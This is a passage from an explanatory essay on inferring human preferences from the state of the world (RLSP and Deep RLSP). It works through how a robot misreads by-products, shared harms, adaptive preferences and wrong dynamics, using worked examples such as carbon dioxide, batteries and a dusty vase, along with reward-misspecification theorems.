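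None of this has made the air dangerous to breathe. *Carbon dioxide*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), sets a limit of 5,000 ppm averaged over a work shift and 30,000 ppm for short exposures, and treats 40,000 ppm as immediately dangerous. Today's outdoor air has less than a tenth of the work-shift limit. An older NIOSH document, also titled *Carbon dioxide* (1994), cites reports of signs of intoxication after half an hour at 50,000 ppm and unconsciousness after a few minutes at 70,000 ppm. The harm comes from the heat the gas traps, which the WMO expects to affect the climate for decades and even centuries.

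Under the effort principle, the extra carbon dioxide easily counts as evidence of a preference. It is there only because people dug up and burned an enormous amount of fuel, which they would not have done without strong preferences. The robot can correctly infer that they wanted something, but it still has to work out whether they wanted the energy or the gas.

### How a by-product gets a positive weight

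Suppose that burning a unit of fuel yields one unit of energy and one unit of gas. People value the energy at +5 and the gas at −1, so burning is worth 4 to them, and a Boltzmann-rational person who can either burn the fuel or leave it will burn it 98% of the time. (To keep the arithmetic short, this counts each feature once per unit of fuel and ignores the fact that the gas stays in the air.)

Weights of +2 and +2 also add up to 4, and so do −1 and +5. All these pairs predict the same behaviour and therefore the same s0. The likelihood is flat, as it was for the quasar, but this time along a diagonal, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing that the robot can see.

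The robot's choice among these pairs depends on its prior. A Gaussian centred on zero, equally wide for both weights, favours the pair closest to zero, which is +2 and +2. Gradient ascent from a starting guess of zero reaches the same pair. With both weights at zero, the simulated people burn fuel only half the time, but the reconstructed pasts must contain enough burning to account for the gas in s0. Extra burning adds equal amounts of energy and gas, so the two weights rise together.

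The table compares the true values with the robot's.

| What happens | Energy | Gas | True value | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone burns a unit of fuel | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A clean source supplies the energy | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gas escapes and nobody gets any energy | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Someone removes a unit of gas | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The robot scores burning fuel correctly because it has evidence about that. It misjudges any option that produces energy or carbon dioxide without the other. It would choose fuel over a clean source that cost the same, and it would release carbon dioxide for its own sake. Another century of burning would not correct this, because more evidence of the same kind only determines the sum of the weights on energy and carbon dioxide more precisely. How the robot divides that sum between them still depends on its prior.

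A robot could make the same mistake about oxygen. Burning carbon removes one molecule of oxygen from the air for each molecule of carbon dioxide it produces. People have therefore been reducing the oxygen in the air, though only by a tiny amount compared with the 20.9% that remains. A robot with a precise enough instrument would have a reason to conclude that people want slightly less oxygen, rather than give oxygen a weight of zero.

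The tie breaks when people can get energy without the gas. Suppose a clean source supplies the same energy but costs 0.5 more. If people value the gas at −1, the clean source is better by 0.5 and they choose it 62% of the time. If they value the gas at +2, the clean source is worse by 2.5 and they choose it only 8% of the time. A landscape with many solar farms is therefore evidence that people dislike the gas, provided the robot knows the farms were the more expensive option when people built them. A plant that only removes carbon dioxide from the air and buries it would be better evidence, because a desire for energy could not explain it.

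### Alice's batteries

RLSP made this kind of mistake in the battery room, where it inferred that Alice dislikes batteries because she had used one to run the toy train. The true reward in that room gives no weight to batteries. Alice used up the battery in pursuit of something she wanted, roughly as people produced carbon dioxide in pursuit of energy, but with the sign reversed.

RLSP still delivered the battery. It also did so in an easier version, where the specified reward already included keeping the train running. The penalties on change worked in the easier version only if the researchers made them small.

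When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting state, RLSP still inferred the wrong weight and still delivered the battery. The weight was slightly smaller, since one battery might have been gone before Alice began. RLSP also put a very small positive weight on the train losing charge, because in some of the pasts that were now possible, the train started almost flat and Alice let it stop when she could have kept it running.

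The robot did perform worse when it overestimated how long Alice had been acting. If she had been acting for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function would make her do that. Most of the extra carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is also recent, so a robot that assumed power stations had existed for ten thousand years would struggle to explain why people had only recently started using them.

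Lindner and colleagues reran the room with Deep RLSP, using the original hand-written features, and the robot again delivered the battery. They also tried AverageFeatures, a much cruder method that ignores the past and rewards the robot for whatever features s0 has. Because s0 contained a battery, AverageFeatures inferred that batteries should not be used up, and the robot let the train run down. Deep RLSP avoided this error by simulating the past, but it wrongly inferred a dislike of batteries.

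The wrongly inferred dislike did no harm because the only way to use up a battery in the room was to put it in the train, so the same action was best under both the true reward and the mistaken one.

Adding a bin would change that. Suppose Alice keeps a drawer of spare batteries for her torch, more than the train will need, and the drawer and the bin are both beside the purple door. Any negative weight on batteries would then give the robot a reason to throw the spares away, whereas a robot that followed only the specified reward would leave them in the drawer.

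The train itself may also stop. Suppose it has just received a battery and will run for ten more steps, one spare remains, and the robot has inferred a reward of +1 for each step the train runs and −2 for each step a spare battery exists. Keeping the spare until the train needs it adds −20 to the total reward, and the ten extra steps of running add only +10, so the robot throws the spare away and the train stops when its battery runs out. With a weight of −0.5 on the battery, the robot would have kept the spare and delivered it on time. A robot that has correctly inferred that Alice wants the train to run can therefore still let it stop, depending on the size of a weight that should have been zero.

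In the room with the bin, a robot that infers preferences does worse than one that infers nothing. Shah and colleagues conclude from their tests of the planning horizon that RLSP "does not hurt", because at worst the robot did about as well as with the specified reward alone. This is a fair summary for rooms where the robot has few options.

### A harm that everyone shares

So far, we have treated the people who burned the fuel as one person, Alice, who gets all the energy and bears all the harm. In reality, each person gets the energy from their own fuel but shares the harm with everyone else.

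Suppose a million people can each burn one unit of fuel. The energy is worth 5 to the person who burns it. The gas from each unit does 20 worth of harm, spread evenly, so each person's share is 0.00002. Anyone deciding alone gains almost exactly 5 by burning. If everyone burns, each person gains 5 but suffers a million small shares of harm, which add up to 20. Everyone ends up 15 worse off than if nobody had burned anything, and no one person could have prevented this by abstaining.

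RLSP would explain this outcome as the choices of one person, Alice, who bears the full harm of 20. Under the true weights, she would lose 15 by burning a unit of fuel, so she would burn one only about once in three million opportunities. Because people have burned fuel at every opportunity, the robot would all but rule out the true weights. Even if it were told that Alice gains 5 from the energy, it would infer from her constant burning that the harm is much less than 5.

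The same thing happens in a shared kitchen. Four flatmates each value a clean sink at 2, but whoever washes up loses 3 in effort. No one washes up, although a clean sink would be worth 8 to the household. A robot that models the household as one person will infer that it values a clean sink at less than 3, or even prefers a dirty one.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that people in real environments constrain one another. They expect such settings to require new algorithms.

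Shah and colleagues sketch a way to use the fact that many people shaped the world, though for a different purpose. They want to separate a person's task from the background conditions the person respected while doing it, such as not breaking vases. If several people with different goals shaped the environment, the robot could let the task weights differ from person to person and assume that everyone shares the weights on background conditions.

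This could work well for vases, but it could make the carbon dioxide error worse. Suppose people burn the earlier example's fuel, which was worth 4 to burn, for nine different purposes, such as heating, driving and smelting. Each purpose has its own weight, and all of them share the weight on gas. The robot needs each purpose's weight plus the gas weight to equal 4, and the solution closest to zero is 0.4 for every purpose and 3.6 for the gas. With one purpose, the gas weight was 2. With n purposes, it is 4n/(n + 1), because one large weight on the gas replaces n large weights on the purposes. The more varied the uses of energy, the more it looks to the robot as though people want the gas itself.

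A better model would represent a million separate people, each bearing a small share of the harm. Under that model, someone who hates the gas and someone who is indifferent to it burn fuel at practically the same rate, since a share of 0.00002 changes the odds by only 0.002%. The robot would therefore find almost no evidence about the gas in s0, and would remain uncertain whether people dislike it instead of concluding that they don't.

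A robot could learn more from decisions that people make jointly, which it would miss if it measured only the air. A person who votes for a binding limit on everyone's fuel is choosing between the full 5 and the full 20, so the vote gives information that their own fuel use does not. The WMO says that the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 sought to turn climate commitments into concrete actions.

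### Preferences that form within a life

People also adjust to their surroundings within a lifetime. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what they can and cannot have. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and expressed no anger about it. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand clean water from the local authorities.

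RLSP handles the fox's case fairly well. If the robot knows that the fox cannot reach the grapes, it will not infer from the untouched bunch that the fox dislikes them. A robot that asked the fox would get a false answer. But RLSP does not learn that the fox would enjoy the grapes either, and if the robot wrongly believed that the fox could reach them, it would also conclude that the fox dislikes them.

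Adaptive preferences become harder to handle once people act on them. For example, suppose Alice loved playing the piano but moved into a flat with thin walls. She gradually lost interest, sold the piano and put a bookcase in its place. A robot that sees the bookcase correctly infers that she wants it there. If she later moves to a detached house, she may want a piano again, but the robot will still be trying to keep the corner for the bookcase.

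The wish for oxygen is different because it does not depend on a restriction that somebody might lift. People who knew everything about oxygen and could choose any atmosphere would still want one with oxygen. Better information alone changed what the women in Nussbaum's example asked for. Nussbaum and Amartya Sen both argue that public policy should not take people's satisfaction at face value when it may result from deprivation. RLSP cannot tell whether a preference results from deprivation, since somebody who gave up the piano because of the walls leaves behind the same room as somebody who got bored with it.

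RLSP misses the evolved preference for oxygen because nobody arranged the atmosphere to satisfy it. RLSP can detect an adaptive preference accurately, but a robot that acts on that preference may help preserve the conditions that produced it.

### Evolution as a second optimiser

One might reply that the robot should simulate both Alice and evolution, since natural selection also produced the present state of the world, including people's bodies and brains. The robot could look for preferences that would have helped people's ancestors survive in air with 20.9% oxygen. A version of the effort principle would also apply, because lungs are complex organs that take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and animals probably wouldn't have them if oxygen made no difference.

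This would probably get oxygen right. But selection favours whatever leads to more surviving descendants, and people value many things that do not. They use contraception, adopt unrelated children and join celibate religious orders. A robot that took reproductive success as people's goal would regard all of these as mistakes. It could treat selection as the cause of people's preferences instead of as a statement of them, but then it would need to know how selection for reproduction produced brains that want other things. Nobody can model that process as well as they can model the dynamics of a gridworld.

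Natural selection has not even produced a reliable felt preference for oxygen. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, which is why people get no warning in a room full of nitrogen. That urge was presumably enough for their ancestors, who seldom ran short of oxygen without also accumulating carbon dioxide. A robot that studied the human body would learn that people hate breathing air with a lot of carbon dioxide, but not whether they prefer 278 ppm to 427 ppm, because the body barely registers the difference and the damage comes through the climate.

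Evolution also has by-products. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and we need not suppose that redness itself helped anyone survive. The robot could not tell whether people wanted the energy or the gas, and it would face the same question about every trait it examined.

A more modest version of the idea would use evolution only to set the robot's prior. People probably need conditions roughly like those their ancestors lived in, so the robot could start by assuming that large departures from those conditions are bad. It would then protect the oxygen without any evidence of human effort. It would also protect smallpox, which people's ancestors lived with for many centuries, unless it let evidence of human effort override the prior. Overriding the prior would give the right answer for smallpox, because people worked very hard to eradicate it, but it could bring back the original error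 for carbon dioxide, because people's efforts would seem to show that they prefer a concentration above the prior's 278 ppm.

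## The dusty vase and a wrong model of how the world changes

The robot that gave carbon dioxide a positive weight had a correct model of the chemistry, and its only mistake was about which results of burning fuel people wanted. A robot can also go wrong at an earlier stage, by misjudging how the world changes when nobody acts on it.

Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but does not know that dust gathers by itself. It finds dust on Alice's vase. The robot assumes that dust appears only where somebody puts it, and Alice is the only person who has been in the room, so it concludes that she wants her vase dusty.

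Shah and Krasheninnikov use a dusty vase to make the opposite point. A robot that knows about dust knows that a vase becomes dusty without any effort from Alice, so it has no reason to put any particular value on dusty or clean vases. A robot that is wrong about dust applies the effort principle in the same way and reaches a different conclusion only because of that mistake.

Shah's example is a thought experiment. None of the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues describe contains dust, and in all of them the robot had a correct model of how the world changes. The closest is the room with the toy train, but the paper has no version in which the robot's model omits the fact that the train moves by itself.

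### Ten steps and some dust

An example with illustrative numbers shows how large the error can be. The vase starts clean, and the robot finds it dusty ten steps later. At each step Alice can wipe the vase, put dust on it or leave it alone. The robot considers three possibilities equally likely. If Alice wants the vase clean, she wipes it with probability 0.5 at every step and never adds dust. If she wants it dusty, she adds dust with probability 0.5 whenever it is clean and never wipes it. If she is indifferent, she wipes it or adds dust, each with probability 0.01, by accident or on a whim.

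In truth, dust settles on a clean vase that nobody touches with probability 0.3 per step. The robot believes this probability is zero.

Under the true dynamics, if Alice wants the vase clean, a clean vase becomes dusty in a given step only if she leaves it alone and dust settles, which has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A dusty vase becomes clean with probability 0.5. In the long run the vase is therefore dusty 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5) of the time, or 23%, and ten steps are more than enough to reach that level. If she is indifferent, a clean vase becomes dusty with probability 0.304 per step and a dusty one becomes clean with probability 0.01, so the vase is dusty about 95% of the time after ten steps. If she wants dust, the vase is almost certain to be dusty.

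In the robot's model of how the world changes, dust comes only from Alice. If she wants the vase clean, it cannot be dusty. If she is indifferent, the vase has about a 9% chance of being dusty, because she would have to add dust on a rare whim and not wipe it off again. If she wants dust, the vase stays clean only if she passes up ten chances in a row to add it, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

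| | Alice wants it clean | Alice is indifferent | Alice wants it dusty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dusty vase, true dynamics | 0.23 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a dusty vase, robot's dynamics | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| What the robot should believe | 11% | 43% | 46% |
| What the robot does believe | 0% | 8% | 92% |

With the true dynamics, the dust is almost no evidence about whether Alice likes dust or doesn't care, since it multiplies the odds that she likes it by only 1.06. It is some evidence against her wanting the vase clean, because she would probably have wiped it. With the robot's model of the dynamics, the dust multiplies the odds that she likes dust rather than doesn't care by eleven, and it rules out her wanting the vase clean.

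That last error may be the worse one. An Alice who wants her vase clean will still have a dusty one 23% of the time, because she hasn't got round to cleaning it. Whenever the robot arrives at such a moment, it assigns the truth a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. RLSP would assign it a small positive probability, because its Boltzmann-rational Alice occasionally makes every mistake open to her, including putting dust on a vase she wants clean. If she did so once in a thousand steps, the zero in the second row would become about 0.002.

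### Changing what the robot believed beforehand

Perhaps the robot should be less sure that the vase started clean. If it allows a 50% chance that the vase was dusty ten steps ago, its belief that Alice wants dust falls from 92% to 67%, because an indifferent Alice would probably have left old dust where it was. But its belief that she wants the vase clean rises only to about one in 3,000, because the robot has to suppose that the vase started dusty and that she then failed to wipe it ten times in a row. If the robot has the true dynamics, its beliefs hardly change, because after ten steps of settling and wiping, the vase's state depends almost entirely on what happened during those steps.

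A more obvious remedy is a better prior. Hardly anyone wants dusty vases, so suppose the robot gives the hypothesis that Alice wants dust a prior of 1% and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. It then becomes 18% confident that she wants dust. The right answer would be 1.7%, but 18% may be low enough to keep the robot from doing anything silly.

An equal division isn't very realistic either, since most people who own a vase would rather have it clean. With priors of 90% for clean, 9% for indifferent and 1% for dusty, the robot ends up 55% confident that Alice wants dust. In its model, the dust rules out a preference for clean, and is eleven times as likely if she wants dust as if she is indifferent. That more than makes up for the ninefold difference between the two priors. With the true dynamics, the same priors would leave the robot 69% confident that she wants the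 vase clean and 3% confident that she wants it dusty.

More evidence of the same kind makes the robot's error worse. If Alice has three vases, treats each one separately, and all three are dusty, the robot's odds that she likes dust rather than doesn't care about it rise by a factor of about 1,300, when they should rise by a factor of 1.2. Assuming that she has lived there longer doesn't help much. With equal priors and 100 steps instead of ten, the robot is still 70% confident that she likes dust, and its confidence never falls below two thirds, however many steps it assumes.

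### When the robot could notice

Nothing in the original calculation would alert the robot to its mistake. Its model gave a dusty vase a probability of 36%, averaged over the three hypotheses, so finding one would not be surprising.

Now suppose the robot also believes that people can wipe vases but cannot put dust on them. Under this model, a clean vase can never become dusty, so all three hypotheses have a likelihood of zero. Applying Bayes' rule then means dividing zero by zero, and RLSP has the same problem because its gradient has p(s0 | θ) in the denominator. The robot learns nothing about what Alice wants, but it can tell that its model of the world is wrong, because the model rules out the dusty vase it sees.

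A Boltzmann-rational Alice takes every available action with nonzero probability, whatever her weights θ, because exp(Q) is never zero. A past that is possible under one θ is therefore possible under all of them. So whether the likelihood is zero depends only on whether the robot's assumptions allow some route from a permitted starting state to s0.

If the robot's wrong model includes no way for the vase to become dusty, the error is detectable. The error stays hidden if the model includes something Alice could have done to make the vase dusty, because the robot then attributes the dust to her preferences. This becomes more likely the more the robot knows about what people can do. A real person can put dust on a vase, for instance by emptying a vacuum cleaner over it, and a robot that knows this can explain the dust without discovering that its model is wrong.

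Shah and colleagues encountered the detectable kind of error in their own tests. When they gave RLSP the correct starting state but the wrong planning horizon, it often detected that no past of that length connected the start to s0. They therefore used the uniform prior over starting states for those tests, but that prior can prevent RLSP from detecting the error. In the version of the dusty room where Alice cannot add dust, a robot that allows a 50% chance of a dusty start can explain the dust by concluding that the vase was dusty all along. It ends up 52% confident that she wants dust and 47% confident that she is indifferent, so it is practically certain that she does not want the vase clean.

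Exact zeros are rare outside small worlds, so a practical test has to look for observations that are improbable under every hypothesis. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test for robot arms. For example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people want includes distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot would pick the hypothesis that fits the push best, even if the fit is poor. The robot in the paper also estimates a number β for each hypothesis, which measures how closely the person's behaviour fits it. A β of zero means that, under that hypothesis, the person might as well be acting at random. If β is low for every hypothesis, that is evidence that none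 of them explains the push.

Bobu and colleagues study missing objectives rather than wrong dynamics, though their test could in principle catch either. It would miss the dusty vase, because an Alice who wants dust explains the vase almost perfectly, so β would be high. They acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis, especially if it has an expressive set to choose from, and that only a lot more input of different kinds will show that no single hypothesis explains everything.

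A real house has plenty of such evidence, because dust also lies behind the fridge and on top of the wardrobe. If everything started clean and Alice can touch only one object per step, no ten-step past can explain eleven dusty objects, so the robot again computes a likelihood of zero. But it gets this result only if it looks behind the fridge and requires a single explanation to cover both the dust there and the dust on the vase.

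The prior that most people want clean vases provides a weaker warning. A robot that starts out 90% sure of this assigns a probability of less than 2% to finding a dusty vase, so finding one should be surprising. But in a house with several hundred objects, a few observations that unlikely are normal.

Watching Alice would expose the mistake much sooner. Suppose the robot sees all ten steps, in which she never touches the vase and dust settles on it during the third. An indifferent Alice would leave the vase alone with a probability of 82%. An Alice who wants dust would have to pass up her first three chances to add some, which has a probability of 12.5%. With equal priors, the robot's confidence that she wants dust is then 13% instead of 92%, even if it still knows nothing about how dust behaves. It has also seen dust appear on a vase that nobody touched, which is impossible under its model.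 Shah expects RLSP to be much more fragile than inverse reinforcement learning on large-scale recordings of people's behaviour when the dynamics are slightly wrong. The vase shows one reason: a recording separates what Alice did from what happened around her, while a robot that sees only s0 has to rely on its model to separate them.

The dynamics also include what Alice's own actions can achieve. In a post on how misspecified models mislead inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn about believing that somebody can do something they cannot, a mistake that a robot could make with the fox and the grapes. If the vase is on a shelf that Alice cannot reach, it will be dusty with a probability of 97% whatever she wants. A robot with the correct rate of settling dust should therefore learn nothing from the dusty vase and leave each hypothesis at 33%. If the same robot believes she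 can reach the shelf, it lowers the probability that she wants the vase clean to 11%.

### Human upkeep mistaken for nature

The false belief that dust never settles causes a different error when the vase is clean. With the true dynamics and equal priors, a clean vase should make the robot 93% confident that Alice wants it clean, because a neglected vase would almost certainly have become dusty. But the mistaken robot expects a clean vase to stay clean unless somebody interferes, so it ends up 52% confident that she wants it clean and 48% confident that she doesn't care, even if she has wiped it every other day for years.

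The robot would fail Alice even if it correctly guessed that she wants the vase clean. It expects the vase to stay clean by itself, so it has no reason to plan any dusting. If Alice stops dusting because she has a robot to do it, nobody will dust the vase.

People have made this mistake about a whole landscape. *Reading Forest History Backwards* (Fairhead and Leach, 1995) studies Kissidougou, a prefecture in Guinea where most of the 800 or so villages stand inside islands of dense forest surrounded by savanna. From 1893, colonial officials assumed that forest had once covered the whole region and that the villagers had destroyed it by farming and burning. On that view, the islands were what remained of the original forest, and nobody had worked to create them.

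In fact the villagers had created them. Fires sweep the savanna every dry season, and forest becomes established only where something keeps the fire out. People cut the grass around their villages for thatch and fencing, tethered cattle where they grazed down the rest, and made firebreaks. Before colonial rule they also planted rings of fast-growing silk cotton trees as fortifications, and other forest trees grew up in their shelter. When people abandoned a village, its forest often shrank.

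The officials were doing something close to state-based inference, with the dynamics reversed. They assumed that the land would be forest if people left it alone, so the savanna looked like evidence of what people did to trees. Under the true dynamics much of it would have been savanna anyway, and the islands were the evidence of effort. The same mistake therefore led them to credit nature with the villagers' work and to see the villagers as careless of forest. (Some of the work is weak evidence of a preference for forest as such. People who cut grass for a roof were also clearing a firebreak, so part of the forest was a by-product, and the climate had been getting wetter since the middle of the nineteenth century.)

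The officials' error stayed hidden because burning seemed to explain the savanna, and the botanists, foresters and administrators kept confirming one another's conclusions. Fairhead and Leach eventually exposed it using separate lines of evidence. They compared villagers' oral histories with early written descriptions of the vegetation, and aerial photographs from 1952 with recent ones. The photographs showed that forest cover had increased during the period policymakers considered most destructive. Environment and development agencies working in the area accepted the analysis in 1993, a century after the policy began.

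In California, the upkeep became easier to see after it stopped. *Land management explains major trends in forest structure and composition* (Knight, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs 3,000 years of forest around two lakes in the Klamath Mountains from pollen and charcoal in the lake beds, fire scars on trees, and the oral history of the Karuk and Yurok tribes. Both tribes burned the forest regularly, for example to encourage acorns and berries and keep trails open. The Little Ice Age, a cool and wet period from roughly 1200 to 1900, should have favoured dense, shady forest, but the forest stayed open and the researchers found more charcoal from that period. They conclude that climate alone cannot explain this.

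Before colonisation, the typical weight of living trees was about 128 tonnes per hectare at one lake and 104 at the other. The modern figures are above 250 and 300, the highest in either record. A visitor in 1850 who thought the open forest was natural would have seen no harm in banning fires. Fire suppression ended lightning fires too, so the increase can't be attributed only to the loss of tribal burning, and researchers still disagree about how far Indigenous burning shaped California as a whole. But the method suits the robot's problem, because Knight and colleagues used independent knowledge of the climate to work out what the forest should have looked like without people, and then compared that with the actual forest.

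### Whether a capable system would know about dust

Shah isn't very worried about this. How dust behaves is an empirical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a powerful AI system should learn it the way it learns everything else about the world. Learning the values is supposed to be the hard part of reward learning.

This is convincing for dust itself. A language model can already state that dust settles, and a robot could learn this by observation. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect a robot to learn the dynamics while it acts and to simulate the past better as its model improves. If the robot wiped the vase and nobody touched it for ten steps, the robot would have a 97% chance of seeing dust return, and one sighting would refute the belief that dust never settles. The robot would then have to rerun the inference from a stored record of s0, ideally before it acted on its earlier conclusion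 and put dust on Alice's other vases.

The robot needs to know how likely dust is to settle, as well as that it settles at all. If it puts the probability at 0.01 per step instead of 0.3, it will still be 84% confident that Alice wants dust. That is a big mistake about the rate, but Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild mistakes about how a person behaves can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

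A theorem gives Shah's argument some formal support and also shows where it weakens. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. Its choice reveals which it treats as more likely to work, and enough choices of this sort pin down the probabilities. If P is the true probability of some change in one step and P̂ is the value recovered from the agent, then

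|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible.

Suppose an agent handles goals of 100 stages and always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. For dust that settles with probability 0.3, the error is at most 0.07, so this agent cannot treat settling as impossible. For a change with a probability of 0.001 per step, the error can be as large as 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The theorem allows this agent to treat any change with a probability below about 2% per step as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such rare transitions.

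Rare changes matter more to a robot that reconstructs the past than to one that only plans ahead. A change with a probability of 0.001 per step will probably not happen in the next 100 steps, so a robot can do most of its tasks without knowing about it. But if Alice has lived in the house for 5,000 steps, the change has almost certainly happened. Sunlight fades curtains at about this rate. A robot that did not know this might see that Alice's curtains are paler than the fabric in the shop and conclude that she bleached them.

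The theorem only sets a minimum on what a capable agent must know, and a real system may know far more, including things it has read about curtains. But the proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the dynamics never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Alice's room fails the last condition because nobody can mend a broken vase. Irreversible changes like this provide some of the best evidence for RLSP, so the guarantee doesn't apply where it would be most useful to the method.

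Upkeep creates a further difficulty because a robot usually learns about houses from ones where people live. If the vases in a well-kept home are always clean and the robot doesn't notice who wipes them, it may learn that vases stay clean on their own. Its predictions will be correct as long as the wiping continues, so it will have no reason to look for the person responsible. The officials in Guinea made a similar mistake, though they were capable people and could have asked the villagers.

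Existing experiments do not settle how well state-based inference would work with dynamics that a robot has learned itself. Lindner and colleagues trained Deep RLSP to simulate backwards in time, but they used an accurate simulator to correct the learned model's transitions. They also began with very short pasts and lengthened them gradually, partly to stop errors in the learned models from compounding. Such errors could matter for the dusty vase, because dust takes weeks to settle and the robot would have to simulate a long past.

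Some researchers use video generators as learned simulators of the physical world. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them with pairs of prompts that described the same driving or robot-arm scene with one physical detail changed, such as whether a car accelerates or brakes. The test checked whether the two videos differed as physics predicts. No model scored above 52%. The models did best when the change was easy to see, averaging 40.4% for differences in force and 14.2% for differences in surface friction. RLSP depends on comparisons of this kind because it must work out how the room would look if Alice had acted differently, and a thin layer of dust is hard to see. But a household robot need not use a video generator as its model of the world, and newer generators may do better.

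Learned models can also default to what was common in training. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on some physical rules far more often than others, which may still predict by the common rule when a video shows a rare one. In Alice's case, a robot might assume an ordinary rate of dust although she lives next to a building site. Their remedy separates how well each rule explains the video from how often it occurred in training, so a designer can reduce the influence of frequency. It improved predictions for rare rules too, which supports Shah's view that this is an ordinary empirical problem that researchers can make progress on. The remedy needs a video that shows the rule, which for dust would mean filming a vase that everyone in the house had agreed to leave alone.

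## Whether a small error in the world model can cause a large error about preferences

The robot that misread the dusty vase had a badly wrong estimate of how likely dust was to settle. If it had put the chance at 0.29 per step instead of the correct 0.3, its belief that Alice wants dust would have been off by only about 0.2 percentage points. If errors about preferences were always proportional to errors about the world, designers could make state-based inference safe by improving the robot's model until the remaining error no longer mattered.

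Skalse and Abate prove that in inverse reinforcement learning, under the most widely used models of human behaviour, any error in the dynamics, however small, can lead to an inferred reward that has little to do with the true one. In other proofs and experiments, the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the dynamics. The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what people could want and use different measures of error.

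### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Comparing the weights of two rewards can be a very misleading way to judge how similar the rewards are. Suppose Alice gives the purple door +1 and each broken vase −5, and the robot infers +10 and −50. Both weights are far off, yet the robot ranks every plan exactly as she does. Now suppose her weights are +0.01 and −0.05, and the robot infers −0.01 and +0.05. Neither weight is off by more than 0.1, but the robot ranks plans in the opposite order from hers.

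Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that depends on how two rewards rank policies. The calculation first removes whatever cannot affect the ranking, including potential shaping (the kind of change that hid the quasar's weight) and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another, so that the action is worth the same on average. The calculation then scales what is left of each reward to a length of 1, which makes +1 and −5 identical to +10 and −50. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

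The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from a reward that ranks them all equally, so a robot with an error of 0.5 may have learned nothing useful. (Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, though their formula gives about 0.71 for a right angle.) If the distance is small, a robot that switches to a policy the inferred reward ranks higher can do only limited harm, as measured by the true reward. If the distance is large, some such switch would do a lot of harm.

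How a reward function ranks policies depends on what actions lead to, so the distance between the same two reward functions can be 0 in one world and 1 in another.

### Two rewards on a slippery floor

Skalse and Abate call the robot's model of behaviour ε-robust to a given mistake if every reward the robot could infer from the person's policy is within ε of the true one. They also require that the robot's inferences would be this accurate if its model were correct, and that the model can account for any policy the person might follow. They prove (Theorem 5) that the model of a robot with the wrong dynamics is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The theorem applies to every model of behaviour that is unaffected by S′-redistribution. Most are, including perfect optimisation and the usual versions of Boltzmann-rationality, because redistribution never changes what an action is worth on average.

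One of their examples is a board whose edges wrap round, so that a figure leaving on the right comes back on the left. On a dry floor the figure moves the way it chooses. On a slippery floor, choosing "right" moves it straight right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time, and the other directions work similarly. These two rewards, with illustrative numbers, pay the figure according to how it actually moves:

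| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" is worth 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing "left" is worth −1 under both, and "up" and "down" are worth 0. On the dry floor, the two rewards are exact opposites.

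Suppose Alice lives with the slippery floor but the robot believes it is dry. It sees her repeatedly choose "right" and concludes that she likes moving straight right. This is correct if she has the first reward, but if she has the second, she dislikes moving straight right and accepts it only to get the diagonal moves. In that case, the robot will take her the wrong way once the floor is dry. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the robot has to give the same answer for both. Since the rewards are 1 apart on a dry floor, any answer will be at least 0.5 from at least one of them.

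The inferred reward becomes dangerous when the robot uses it under different dynamics. If the robot instead plans with the same wrong model it used to infer Alice's reward, it will mostly do what she did, because it picked the reward to reproduce her behaviour. A false reward can therefore be good enough to imitate someone, but Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what the person wants.

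The theorem covers any difference between the robot's model and reality, even one much smaller than the difference between a slippery floor and a dry one. Suppose an action leads to outcome A 30% of the time in the robot's model and 30.1% of the time in reality, and otherwise to outcome B. If we add 700 to the reward for A and subtract 300 from the reward for B, the action is worth the same as before in the robot's model, because 0.3 × 700 equals 0.7 × 300. In reality it is worth 1 more. Changes a thousand times larger would make it worth 1,000 more, and reversing their signs would make it worth 1,000 less. All these rewards fit Alice's behaviour equally well in the robot's model.

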